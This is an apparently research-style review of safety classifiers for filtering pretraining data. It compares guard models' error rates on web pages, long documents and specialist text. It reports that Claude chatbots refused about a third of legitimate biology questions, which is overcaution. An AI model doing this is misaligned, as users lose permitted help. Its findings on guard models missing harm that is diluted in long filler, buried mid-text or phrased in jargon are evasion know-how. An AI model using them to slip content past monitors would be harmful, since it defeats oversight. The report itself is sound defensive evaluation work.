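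Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger open-weight model, with 501 billion weights and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. In the introduction, the company writes that it filtered harmful content and personal information from the pretraining data. The one-paragraph section on safety filtering names no classifier. Apart from personal data and duplicates, it mentions removing only "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual or otherwise explicit material. It doesn't mention removing text about weapons, though someone who read only the introduction might well assume the filter covered it. Reflection AI adds that its future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's filter had little or none.

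The report describes quality filters in far more detail. Reflection AI tested two widely used public classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of web documents that its staff had hand-picked as difficult, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5. DCLM scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu 0.52. The company then trained its own classifier on several hundred thousand documents labelled by a language model, and that classifier scored 0.91.

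The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers were built for documents, but they did badly when judged by another developer's standard of quality. A chat guard model has to adapt to a new kind of text as well as a new standard, which is a reason to expect better results from a filter trained on the developer's own labels. The comparison is imperfect because developers may agree more on what is "harmful" than on what is "high quality."

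Reflection AI's figures also show why AEGIS's speed matters. After removing exact duplicates, the company had 97 billion web documents, which it sorted by subject with lightweight classifiers. Running a seven-billion-weight guard model on all of them would be very expensive. Removing near-duplicates and low-quality pages cut the web text, excluding pages in other languages, from 111 trillion tokens to fewer than 10 trillion, so a developer could run a guard model last, on the text that remained.

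### Error rates and removal rates

Even when a developer names the type of filter, such as "a toxicity classifier", readers learn little about what it removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted the mentions of people that each one deleted. Three were toxicity classifiers. Perspective, a Google service for scoring online comments, deleted 0.13% of the mentions of Western women, and the other two each deleted about 0.9%. One of those two, a small classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset of labelled comments, deleted mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men.

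Some of the vagueness may be deliberate, because publishing exactly which biology documents a filter removes would help people find dangerous material. Publishing error rates doesn't carry that risk. Reflection AI reports that its detector for blank scanned pages has a precision of 98.2%, a recall of 96.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.06%, but gives no such figures for its safety filter. OpenAI, Google and China Mobile also give no error rates where they describe their safety filters.

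*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, whose audit of severe documents found mostly benign ones, used a classifier that scored 4.7% of the documents in the corpus at 3 or higher, which the researchers treated as harmful. When they had a sample labelled again, 85% of the documents the classifier had scored 3 received a lower score, which put them below the line for harmful text. Of those it had scored 4, 98% received a lower score, although some of these may still have counted as harmful. The second round of labels surely contains mistakes too, but readers could not have known from the 4.7% alone that most of the documents at the lowest harmful score probably didn't belong there.

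## Head-to-head accuracy on labelled web pages and moderation data

Few developers publish error rates for their safety filters. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft did so for a filter they had trained on web pages, and they compared it with Llama Guard and Google's Perspective. Their study is the closest thing to a direct comparison of a chat guard model and a document classifier, but they ran Llama Guard only on short texts, not on the web pages.

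### Safe, topical and toxic

Mendu and colleagues argue that a tool with only two labels, safe and toxic, may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the words "self-harm". They use three labels instead. A toxic page promotes a harm or helps people commit it, a topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, and a safe page has nothing to do with the harm. For example, clinical guidelines for eating disorders and a tutorial on ethical hacking are topical, while a pro-anorexia community and a detailed guide to financial fraud are toxic.

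Each page gets a separate label for each of five categories of harm, so a page can be topical in the hate and violence category and safe in the other four. A developer would delete the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

### The test on 491 web pages

To build a test set, Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out any page with even a remote connection to one of the five harms from a million random Common Crawl pages, which left about 50,000. They sampled these by topic so that every harm was represented, then added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house specialists, each with more than five years' experience of judging such content, labelled every page independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed the pages they disagreed on.

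The specialists assigned 167 toxic labels and 211 topical ones. A page can have several labels, so at most about a third of the pages are toxic. Apart from the unrelated pages, the set includes only what GPT-4o identified. Toxic pages that GPT-4o missed probably never reached the specialists, so a classifier's recall on this set doesn't account for them.

The main method tested was a prompt for GPT-4o, which Mendu and colleagues call the Topical and Toxic Prompt, or TTP. It contains detailed guidelines, a few worked examples, and an instruction to reason before answering. They also gave the prompt to three other language models. For Perspective, they split each page into 500-character chunks, took the highest chunk score as the page's score, and flagged pages above 0.4, the threshold that had worked best on a separate development set.

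| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| TTP on GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| TTP on Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TTP on Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| TTP on a 32B version of DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Perspective's precision is close to TTP's, but its recall is only 0.51. Mendu and colleagues say that Google trained it mainly on hate, sexual content and bias. Of the 167 toxic labels, 84 are for hate and violence or for sexual content, so a tool that caught all of those and nothing else would have a recall of about 0.5. The match might be a coincidence, since the scores aren't broken down by category, but it suggests that Perspective lost more recall to its narrow policy than to the length of the pages. Llama Guard's policy is broader, so Perspective's result is weak evidence of how Llama Guard would have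 done.

TTP's lead is probably somewhat inflated. Mendu and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on this evaluation set. They also mention a held-out development set, but it isn't clear how far they kept the two apart. The table also shows that the prompt is closely fitted to GPT-4o. With the same wording, Gemini 2 Flash did about as well as Perspective, and the other two models missed most toxic pages. A developer therefore can't assume that a document policy that works well with one model will work well with another.

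TTP's accuracy also varied by harm. Its F1 was 0.88 on sexual content, 0.77 on illegal activities, and 0.67 on both ideological harm and the combined hate and violence category. On self-inflicted harm its F1 was 0.69, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.83. Only 12 pages in the set are toxic in that category, so these figures are consistent with TTP correctly flagging 10 pages and wrongly flagging 7. Classifying a few pages differently would change the score a lot.

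Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result for hate and violence to the same reporting pages that their filter misclassified. A typical example would be a news story that quotes one politician's abuse of another.

### HarmFormer learns from TTP

Running GPT-4o on every page of a pretraining corpus would be extremely expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used TTP to teach a much smaller model. TTP labelled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, the last two being cleaned-up collections derived from the first. They then drew a training sample in which safe pages were much rarer than on the web. They give its size as 258,000 pages, but the training, development and test sets they report (253,000, 14,000 and 14,000 pages) add up to 281,000. The larger total fits their stated 90:5:5 split, so 258,000 is probably a mistake.

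The resulting classifier, HarmFormer, is a fine-tuned version of Longformer, a model built for long texts. It has 149 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as the original Llama Guard, and reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page, roughly 750 words. A separate output for each of five harms classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic.

HarmFormer reached an F1 of 0.85 on the test pages. Mendu and colleagues also tested Hate-BERT, an older hate speech detector, which scored only 0.39 even after they tuned its threshold. Fine-tuning it on their labelled pages raised its score to 0.81. The choice of model made little difference after fine-tuning, as two other models trained on the same data scored 0.82 and 0.83 when they read 512 tokens. Doubling that length raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85.

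Hate-BERT's score rose from 0.39 to 0.81 after training on documents. This is the study's clearest measurement of what a short-text classifier gains from such training, although Hate-BERT isn't a chat classifier. Some of the gain came from learning four kinds of harm besides hate, and learning to separate topical from toxic content, rather than from seeing whole pages. A guard model with a broad policy would already cover more of this and probably gain less.

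HarmFormer's score of 0.85 measures how often it agrees with TTP, because TTP labelled the test pages too. Mendu and colleagues report no HarmFormer score on the 491 pages that people labelled, so the 0.85 can't be compared with Perspective's 0.63. The source of the labels matters most for self-inflicted harm, where HarmFormer's precision is 0.88 measured against TTP's labels, but TTP's own precision is 0.59 measured against the specialists' labels. HarmFormer apparently learned to reproduce TTP's labels for toxic self-harm content very well, including some of the mistakes.

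A small model can sometimes do better than its teacher when the teacher's errors are random, because the errors partly cancel out in training. But TTP's errors on the reporting pages are consistent, and Mendu and colleagues attribute HarmFormer's trouble with those pages partly to TTP. On hate and violence, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.51, with a recall of 0.44.

### Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation set

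The comparison with Llama Guard uses a public test set from OpenAI. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier and released the set alongside it. The set has 1,680 short texts, 522 toxic and 1,158 not. Developers of guard models usually treat it as a test of user prompts, but its texts come from Common Crawl and from language models. The texts are closer to pretraining documents in origin, though not in length, than those in most guard-model tests.

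OpenAI's policy also makes a distinction similar to the one between topical and toxic content, allowing hate speech quoted for commentary, neutral depictions of violence, and sex education. Neither Microsoft nor Meta wrote the policy, so the set is a reasonably neutral basis for comparison.

Mendu and colleagues merged the set's categories into a single toxic label. They ran Llama Guard with its own policy, then with OpenAI's category descriptions, and then with two examples per category added.

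| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard, own policy | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories and examples | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| TTP | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

"Towards Safer Pretraining" concludes that HarmFormer and TTP are better than existing tools across types of harm and text lengths. But HarmFormer only narrowly beats the best version of Llama Guard. The two have the same precision, and HarmFormer catches about 31 more of the 522 toxic texts.

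Other teams got much better results from Llama Guard on the same set. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.791 for Llama Guard 3, and *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports 0.797. Either figure would put Llama Guard 3 well ahead of HarmFormer and level with TTP.

The reason for the gap is unclear. Mendu and colleagues call their model Llama Guard 3 but cite the 2023 paper about the original Llama Guard, so they may have run the older version. That wouldn't explain the gap, because *GuardReasoner* reports 0.758 for the original, which matches the figure on Nvidia's model card for AEGIS. Mendu and colleagues may have used a different prompt or a different way of turning the model's answer into a label. HarmFormer's score might also change if another team ran it, but the current evidence doesn't support the claim that it beats Llama Guard on short text.

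Short text favours Llama Guard, which is a chat classifier. HarmFormer was trained on whole web pages and still reached 0.73 on isolated sentences and short passages, which is respectable for such a small model. The study does not test a chat classifier on longer text, the test a developer choosing a corpus filter would want.

### Whose labels, and which threshold

A classifier tends to look best on a test set that its own developers labelled. Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.945 for Llama Guard and 0.764 for OpenAI's Moderation API on Meta's test prompts. Llama Guard scored slightly lower than the API on OpenAI's test set, 0.847 to 0.856. Markov and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on sexual content in their own data, 0.970 to 0.871, and Perspective scored higher on toxicity in the Jigsaw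 comments, 0.977 to 0.930. The definitions of toxicity didn't match exactly, and Markov and colleagues conclude that the policy behind the training data has to match the intended use.

By this standard, Microsoft's 491 pages favour TTP, and HarmFormer's test pages favour HarmFormer even more. TTP and HarmFormer will probably both be less accurate for a developer whose idea of harm differs from Microsoft's.

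The rankings on OpenAI's set also depend heavily on the threshold. Lek and colleagues flagged a text whenever a model's probability of harm exceeded 0.5. At that setting, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.791, WildGuard 0.726 and the largest Qwen3Guard 0.685. Their AUPRC scores were much closer, at 0.873, 0.852 and 0.862. Mendu and colleagues report only precision, recall and F1 for Llama Guard, so a different threshold might have removed some of its apparent weakness. Newer versions aren't reliably better either, as Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 (0.737) and AUPRC (0.794) than its predecessor.

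*GuardReasoner* also reports scores for general-purpose models on the same 1,680 texts, where TTP scored 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.62 with an ordinary prompt and 0.77 when it reasoned first, so TTP's more elaborate prompt appears to add a little more. The older GPT-4 scored 0.81 without reasoning. The models often refused to process a text because it was harmful, and *GuardReasoner* counted every refusal as a verdict of "harmful". Refusals would also affect anyone labelling a corpus with a commercial model.

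Some of the set's labels are wrong. *GuardReasoner* sampled cases where its model disagreed with a benchmark's label and showed three people the texts along with the model's verdict and explanation. The three agreed 93.8% of the time, and the paper corrected labels based on their judgments. Because it re-examined only disagreements with its own model, the corrections could hardly have lowered that model's score. Still, mislabelled items are a good reason to ignore differences of one or two hundredths in F1.

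### From the test set to a web crawl

Nearly a third of OpenAI's set is toxic, but TTP labelled only 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic. A filter's precision depends on this base rate. Let *b* be the share of pages that are toxic, *R* the filter's recall and *F* its false-positive rate. Then:

precision = (*b* × *R*) ÷ (*b* × *R* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

The numerator is the share of all pages that are toxic and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all pages that are flagged, toxic or not. The calculation below assumes that *R* and *F* are the same on the web as on the test set.

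Mendu and colleagues don't give false-positive rates, but these can be calculated from their other figures. With its own policy, Llama Guard had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.56, so it caught about 423 of the 522 toxic texts and flagged about 755 texts in total. The other 332 or so were harmless, which is a false-positive rate of about 29% across the 1,158 harmless texts.

Now take 1,000 pages from Common Crawl, of which 41 are toxic and 959 harmless. At the same rates, Llama Guard would catch 33 toxic pages and wrongly flag 275 harmless ones. It would flag 31% of the pages, and only 11% of the flagged pages would be toxic. The same calculation for the other systems gives these figures:

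| System | False-positive rate on the test set | Share of web pages flagged | Share of flagged pages that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 5% | 7% | 30% |
| Llama Guard, own policy | 29% | 31% | 11% |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories and examples | 20% | 22% | 14% |
| HarmFormer | 21% | 24% | 14% |
| TTP | 16% | 19% | 20% |

Perspective, which tied for the lowest F1 on the test set, now has the highest precision. But it would miss 45% of the toxic pages, compared with 19% for Llama Guard with its own policy. Whether Perspective is the better choice depends on how much harmless text the developer is willing to lose.

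These figures are illustrative and almost certainly too pessimistic, because OpenAI's harmless examples include many that resemble harmful ones, while most web pages are shops, recipes and company sites that should be easy for any classifier. The calculation predicts that TTP would flag 19% of Common Crawl, but it labelled 4.1% toxic when Mendu and colleagues ran it on a million pages. Even if all those labels were wrong, its false-positive rate on web pages would be only about 4%, far below the 16% implied by the test set.

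Llama Guard's false positive rate would probably fall on ordinary pages as well, but measuring the drop would require running it on them. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5.2% of them. With that rate and a recall of 0.81, it would flag about 8% of Common Crawl, and 40% of the flagged pages would be toxic. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the same prompts, although its average F1 across six other tests was higher than Llama Guard 3's, 0.85 to 0.78. Since nearly all of a corpus is harmless, Llama Guard 3 could well be the better filter despite its lower F1.

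The 4.1% is also uncertain because it is the share of pages that TTP flagged. If TTP's recall on random pages were 0.79, as it was on the specialists' set, and it never flagged a harmless page, the true share would be 5.2%. If it had the same recall but wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pages, the true share would be 2.7%. The figure includes misinformation and illegal activities, which OpenAI's set doesn't cover.

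### Topical pages outnumber toxic ones

The harmless pages most likely to fool a classifier are the topical ones, and they are common. Mendu and colleagues give their share of each collection, as labelled by TTP:

| Collection | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

A classifier that handled every safe page correctly but flagged all topical pages along with the toxic ones would have a precision of 55% on Common Crawl, 27% on FineWeb and 24% on C4. Mendu and colleagues found that C4 and FineWeb contain more news, health and legal pages and fewer shopping sites than Common Crawl, which they attribute to the collections' quality filters. Developers who run a safety filter after their quality filters will therefore run it on a corpus with a higher share of the pages it is most likely to misjudge.

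Most of the difficulty comes from a few kinds of harm. More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, and both TTP and HarmFormer are most accurate on sexual content. Hate and violence is rarer and harder to classify. In FineWeb, 0.3% of pages are toxic in this category and 3.5% are topical, such as news and history, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten topical pages would remove more topical pages than toxic ones. HarmFormer, which Mendu and colleagues designed to separate toxic pages from topical ones, had a precision of 0.59 on hate and violence in a test set where toxic pages were much more common than they are on the web.

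Markov and colleagues offer a reason why classifiers trained on short texts might struggle here. They repeatedly deleted words from their training examples for as long as the classifier kept flagging the remainder. On average, an example shrank from 722 characters to 16, so a few words were enough to trigger the classifier. They judged that about 97% of these remnants were unsafe. But a news report can contain the same unsafe words as the speech it quotes. Their example "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" is harmless but shares most of its vocabulary with a threat.

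### What nobody has measured

Mendu and colleagues gave six existing models 10,376 text openings taken from web pages and used TTP to judge the results. The models produced toxic text in 26.7% of cases. The rate was 76% for toxic openings and about 10% for those TTP had labelled safe. Errors in TTP's labels affect these figures. The results suggest that models trained on ordinary web data readily reproduce its harms, but they can't show how much a filter would help. Mendu and colleagues leave training a language model on HarmFormer-filtered pages for future work.

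A short literature search found no other study that scores guard models and document classifiers on the same labelled documents, though one may exist. Mendu and colleagues released the labelled pages and the prompt, which are most of what such a test needs. Another team could run Llama Guard on the 491 pages, in chunks as Mendu and colleagues did with Perspective, and report its precision and recall on the topical pages separately.

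The best available indication of how much accuracy a classifier loses on a different kind of text comes from OpenAI, which tested the opposite move, from public text to text sent to a language model. Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and Common Crawl, then tested it on text that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Its AUPRC was 0.417 for hate and 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised these to 0.551 and 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled examples of real customer text raised them to 0.843 and 0.621. Markov and colleagues suspect the public data transferred badly because it was shorter and came from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, whereas customers sent long texts that often contained worked examples for the model. The public datasets also defined harm differently, so the results don't separate the effect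 of different text from the effect of different definitions. A developer who ran Llama Guard on a web crawl would have the same problem.

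## Guard models tested on long, scientific and historical text

Several research teams have tested guard models on text that is longer or more technical than an ordinary chat message. They were studying how well the models protect chatbots, so none of them filtered a corpus or trained a language model on the result. Their tests are still useful for filtering web pages, because each one isolates a feature that documents have and chats usually lack, such as harmless prose around a harmful passage.

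### Harmless documents added to a request

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these passages change a guard model's verdict.

Researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven safety test sets and used a keyword search to find five Wikipedia passages for each. Five classifiers judged every request twice, once alone and once with its passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models using Llama Guard's instructions. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, from about 3% for the most consistent classifier to 24% for Llama Guard 4. In 72% of these cases a correct verdict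 became a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the classifiers missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the question also changed 8.4% of the guard models' verdicts on chatbot replies, even though the replies stayed the same. The researchers read 150 of the changed verdicts and judged that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

The researchers then repeated the first test with 1,569 harmless requests that sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of these changes were for the worse, and false alarms fell overall. The researchers suggest that encyclopedic prose makes a classifier more likely to answer "safe" whatever the request. When filtering web pages, a classifier with this bias could miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise ordinary article, but it could also keep a sober history page with one gruesome quotation.

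The comparison with filtering is loose because a chatbot's guard model is supposed to disregard the retrieved passages, while a corpus filter has to judge the whole page. Two attempted fixes did little. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in most cases, but for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the changes on requests were for the worse. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced the changes by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies.

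### A harmful passage in a long text

One Wikipedia passage had almost as much effect as ten, and She and colleagues concluded that length was probably not the main cause. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them at two levels of strictness, on much longer texts. Each text was a short labelled item from one of 17 safety test sets, mostly chat prompts and replies, placed inside harmless Wikipedia text to make a total of about 250 to 32,000 words. A guard model was correct if it gave the whole text the same label as the item.

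Averaged over all 15 sets of results, the guard models caught 73% of the harmful items in 250-word texts, 61% at 1,000 words and 23% at 32,000 words. The models differed a great deal:

| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
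| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |

The 1,000-word column matters most for web pages, and 1,000 words is also about as much text as AEGIS receives under Nvidia's default character limit. Llama Guard 3 lost more than two fifths of its recall between 250 and 1,000 words, while PolyGuard lost almost none. AEGIS was not in the test, but Nvidia built it from the original Llama Guard, so it would be unwise to assume that it behaves like PolyGuard.

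The models didn't raise many more false alarms as the texts grew longer, but some stopped giving usable answers. At 32,000 words, software could not extract a verdict from 40% of WildGuard's outputs, and the researchers counted these outputs as errors. A corpus pipeline with the settings in Nvidia's example would delete documents that lacked a readable verdict.

To test whether length alone lowered recall, Chen, Wu and Hu also padded texts with repeated copies of the harmful item. Recall fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest of these texts, compared with 51 points when the padding came from Wikipedia. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, meaning that the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text. The models caught 74% of harmful prompts that made up at least half of the words and 32% of those that made up less than 0.5%.

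The researchers traced this to attention, which determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so weight on the filler leaves less for the harmful passage. In the six guard models they examined, the weight on the harmful passage when the model gave its verdict was three to five times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest. The models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with it.

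They then hid parts of the long texts from the models. Recall rose from 48% to 70% when only the harmful passage was visible. The models still classified 24% of the texts as unsafe when the harmful passage was hidden and an equal amount of filler was visible. The filler contained nothing harmful, so some of the original 48% was probably luck.

Dilution should matter more for a page with one dangerous paragraph than for a page that is harmful throughout, which is closer to the texts made of repeated copies. Filler other than English Wikipedia also lowered recall. In a smaller test on the same six models, recall fell by 41 points with chat logs, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia.

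The test design limits what the results can show about filtering a corpus. The harmful items came from chat tests, so a model that caught all of them might still miss harm written as an article. The researchers also discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of a panel of guard models flagged. This kept the labels clean, but it removed the sort of harmless text about harmful subjects that is hard to classify on the real web.

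The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether the topic of the surrounding text matters. Chen, Wu and Hu found that filler on the same subject as the harmful item raised recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler for every model they tested except gpt-oss-safeguard. She et al. found that related passages disturbed verdicts on requests more than random ones did for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, and less for the other two models. The effects are small in both studies, and the results for the gpt-oss family are consistent.

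### Where the passage appears and what comes before it

A guard model can also give different verdicts on the same passage depending on where it appears in a text. Chen, Wu and Hu placed each item at the start, at the end, or at one of three points in between. For prompts in texts of about 16,000 words, recall averaged 31 points higher at the two ends than in the middle. In 250-word texts, the gap was 7 points. For chatbot replies, the start was the best position at every length.

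Lek and colleagues ran a similar test and got a somewhat different result. They moved the decisive words of a prompt to the beginning, middle or end while adding increasing amounts of uninformative filler. Several guard models did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long prompt. The researchers argue that these models are biased by position because each token can draw only on the tokens before it and the verdict comes last.

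Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, stayed close to its best accuracy at every position. It reverses the usual procedure:

1. The software hides some of the words in the text it has to judge.
2. The model predicts the hidden words with the label "safe" in view, and again with the label "unsafe" in view.
3. The software compares how probable the real words were under each label. The score is log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe), and a positive score means "unsafe."

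Every word in the text contributes to this score, whereas an ordinary guard model learns to predict only one word, the verdict. The approach is attractive for documents, but the evidence comes from the model's developers. They also plotted each model's F1 relative to its own peak, so a flat curve means that F1 is steady but not necessarily high. Together the two studies are good evidence that position matters, but they only weakly indicate which position is worst for any particular model.

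The prompt can also affect a guard model's verdict on a reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a harmless prompt and with a harmful one. The guard models were supposed to judge only the reply. The share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the harmful prompt. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It was zero or close to zero for Google's ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

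A developer who enters a document as the chatbot's reply also has to invent a user message, because the format requires one. The same page could get different labels depending on whether that message is "Write an article about poison gas" or "Write an article about the First World War."

### Splitting a long text into pieces

The natural remedy for dilution is to split the text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with long documents and Mendu and colleagues did when using Perspective. Chen, Wu and Hu tested this by splitting each text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, running the guard model on every piece, and labelling the whole text unsafe if the model flagged any piece. With 256-word pieces, the average F1 of six guard models on 32,000-word texts rose from 0.40 to 0.78. On 250-word texts, splitting made the models slightly worse.

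The price is more false alarms. The table gives the average share of harmless texts that the six models wrongly flagged:

| Length of text | 64-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 22% | 14% |
| 1,000 words | 31% | 17% |
| 4,000 words | 44% | 22% |
| 32,000 words | 75% | 35% |

If each piece of a harmless text has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a text of *n* pieces has a probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of at least one. The 14% false-alarm rate on the shortest texts comes mostly from the harmless items themselves, many of which were written to look dangerous. The rise from 14% to 35% with 512-word pieces is consistent with a false-alarm probability of about 0.4% for each extra piece of Wikipedia text. A book of 100,000 words contains about 195 such pieces, so at that rate a harmless book would be flagged more than half the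 time. For a web page of 1,000 words, splitting adds very few false alarms.

The researchers also tried a fix that doesn't split the text. In each model, a small group of attention heads (the parallel units that compute the weights) concentrates on the harmful passage even in long texts. The researchers sharpened those heads so that they put even more weight on the tokens they already weighted most. On their main test, this raised average F1 from 0.65 to 0.76 and the false-positive rate from 17% to 22%. With splitting, the figures were 0.82 and 29%. Sharpening also needs less computation than splitting on long texts, but it works only if the developer has access to the model's parameters.

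About 58% of the texts in that test were harmful, so its F1 scores understate the effect of the extra false alarms on a pretraining corpus, where harmful text is rarer.

### Specialist vocabulary

A guard model may also miss harm because it doesn't know the technical terms. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value that allows for risk, so the user is asking for help with misrepresentation. A general-purpose guard model could easily let the request through.

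The researchers built a guard model for finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia, used GPT-4o to remove irrelevant ones, and had three people vote on the rest, which left 2,646. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless prompts around each term, and other language models wrote the replies. Three more models then labelled each example as unharmful or as one of 13 kinds of harm, and the researchers kept only the examples where at least two labels matched. The training set has 56,653 examples, about a third of them specialised and the rest from general sources.

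ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies in a separate test set of 2,275 examples labelled by domain experts. The method is close to recipe reuse, and the result suggests that a developer can teach a guard model a specialist vocabulary without paying experts to label the whole training set. The size of the advantage is less certain, because ExpGuard's training and test sets come from the same specially built collection, while WildGuard was trained on other data.

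Developers would also need to change the labels to filter a corpus. The researchers label as harmful a question about how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, although they note that this isn't always illegal. Another example asks how a lawyer can use jury selection to exclude people with diverse views. A chatbot may have good reason to be careful with these questions, but few developers would delete a web page about betting odds or jury selection. ExpGuard's prompts and replies are also chat data. The researchers used Wikipedia articles as raw material for the prompts but didn't label the articles themselves.

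### A toxicity classifier on biology answers

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) provides the most direct test of a small, ready-made safety classifier on dangerous scientific knowledge. The test used chatbots' answers to biology questions. One of the classifiers was IBM's Granite Guardian HAP (hate, abuse and profanity), a very small model with 38 million weights.

Mahato first set a threshold for each classifier using 90 legitimate biology questions, so that even a cautious estimate of wrongful interventions stayed below 20%. The main test used 47 groups of prompts. Within a group the topic stays the same, but one prompt is benign and another is dual-use. Selectivity is the share of dual-use prompts on which the classifier intervenes minus the share of benign ones, so a classifier that can't tell them apart scores zero. For comparison, two general-purpose language models screened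 the same answers under written instructions. The table gives selectivity in percentage points:

| Classifier | Answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash | Answers from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Granite HAP | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6 | 27.7 |

On a further 91 legitimate questions, Granite HAP intervened on 4 of Gemini's answers and 7 of o4-mini's, but it didn't separate dual-use prompts from benign ones in these groups. The comparison excluded two other chatbots, both versions of Claude, because they themselves refused about a third of the legitimate questions, exceeding the 20% limit.

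Granite HAP's score of zero may reflect what it was built to detect, since a dangerous laboratory procedure contains no hate, abuse or profanity. Truncation might also explain it. The classifier accepts only 512 tokens, and 1,042 of the 1,736 prompt-and-answer pairs (60%) were longer than that, so it never received their full text. This experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, but scoring the long answers in pieces would help. Mahato also corrected the Granite analysis after the scores were in, so it is best treated as exploratory.

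The two language models disagreed surprisingly often. Both were instructed to choose the mildest action that would prevent practical help with something dangerous. Gemini allowed 1,643 of the 1,664 answers on which both gave a usable verdict, including 508 for which Claude chose an edit, a refusal or a warning. Developers often train a document classifier on labels from a language model, and for dual-use biology the choice of labeller could matter more than the choice of classifier.

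Mahato also wrote a simple rule-based scorer, which shows that the form of a text can be misleading. The version that scored only the answers looked for features such as numbered steps and exact quantities, and it intervened on 98% of legitimate biology questions. These features are just as common in published lab protocols and cookbooks.

### Scanned books and old newspapers

None of these tests includes historical text, although some developers train on a great deal of it because its copyright has expired. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) concluded that the usual toxicity filters are often impractical or unsuitable for public-domain collections. Public-domain text differs from web text in form and content, and much of it was extracted from scanned pages by optical character recognition software, which makes mistakes.

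Scanning errors and outdated language could mislead a filter. Text recognition software can turn "burn" into "bum," which adds a mild insult to a sentence about a fire, or garble a slur so that a classifier no longer recognises it. Old books also contain racial terms that were once ordinary but would now look like abuse, and deleting every book that contains one would remove a large part of the historical record.

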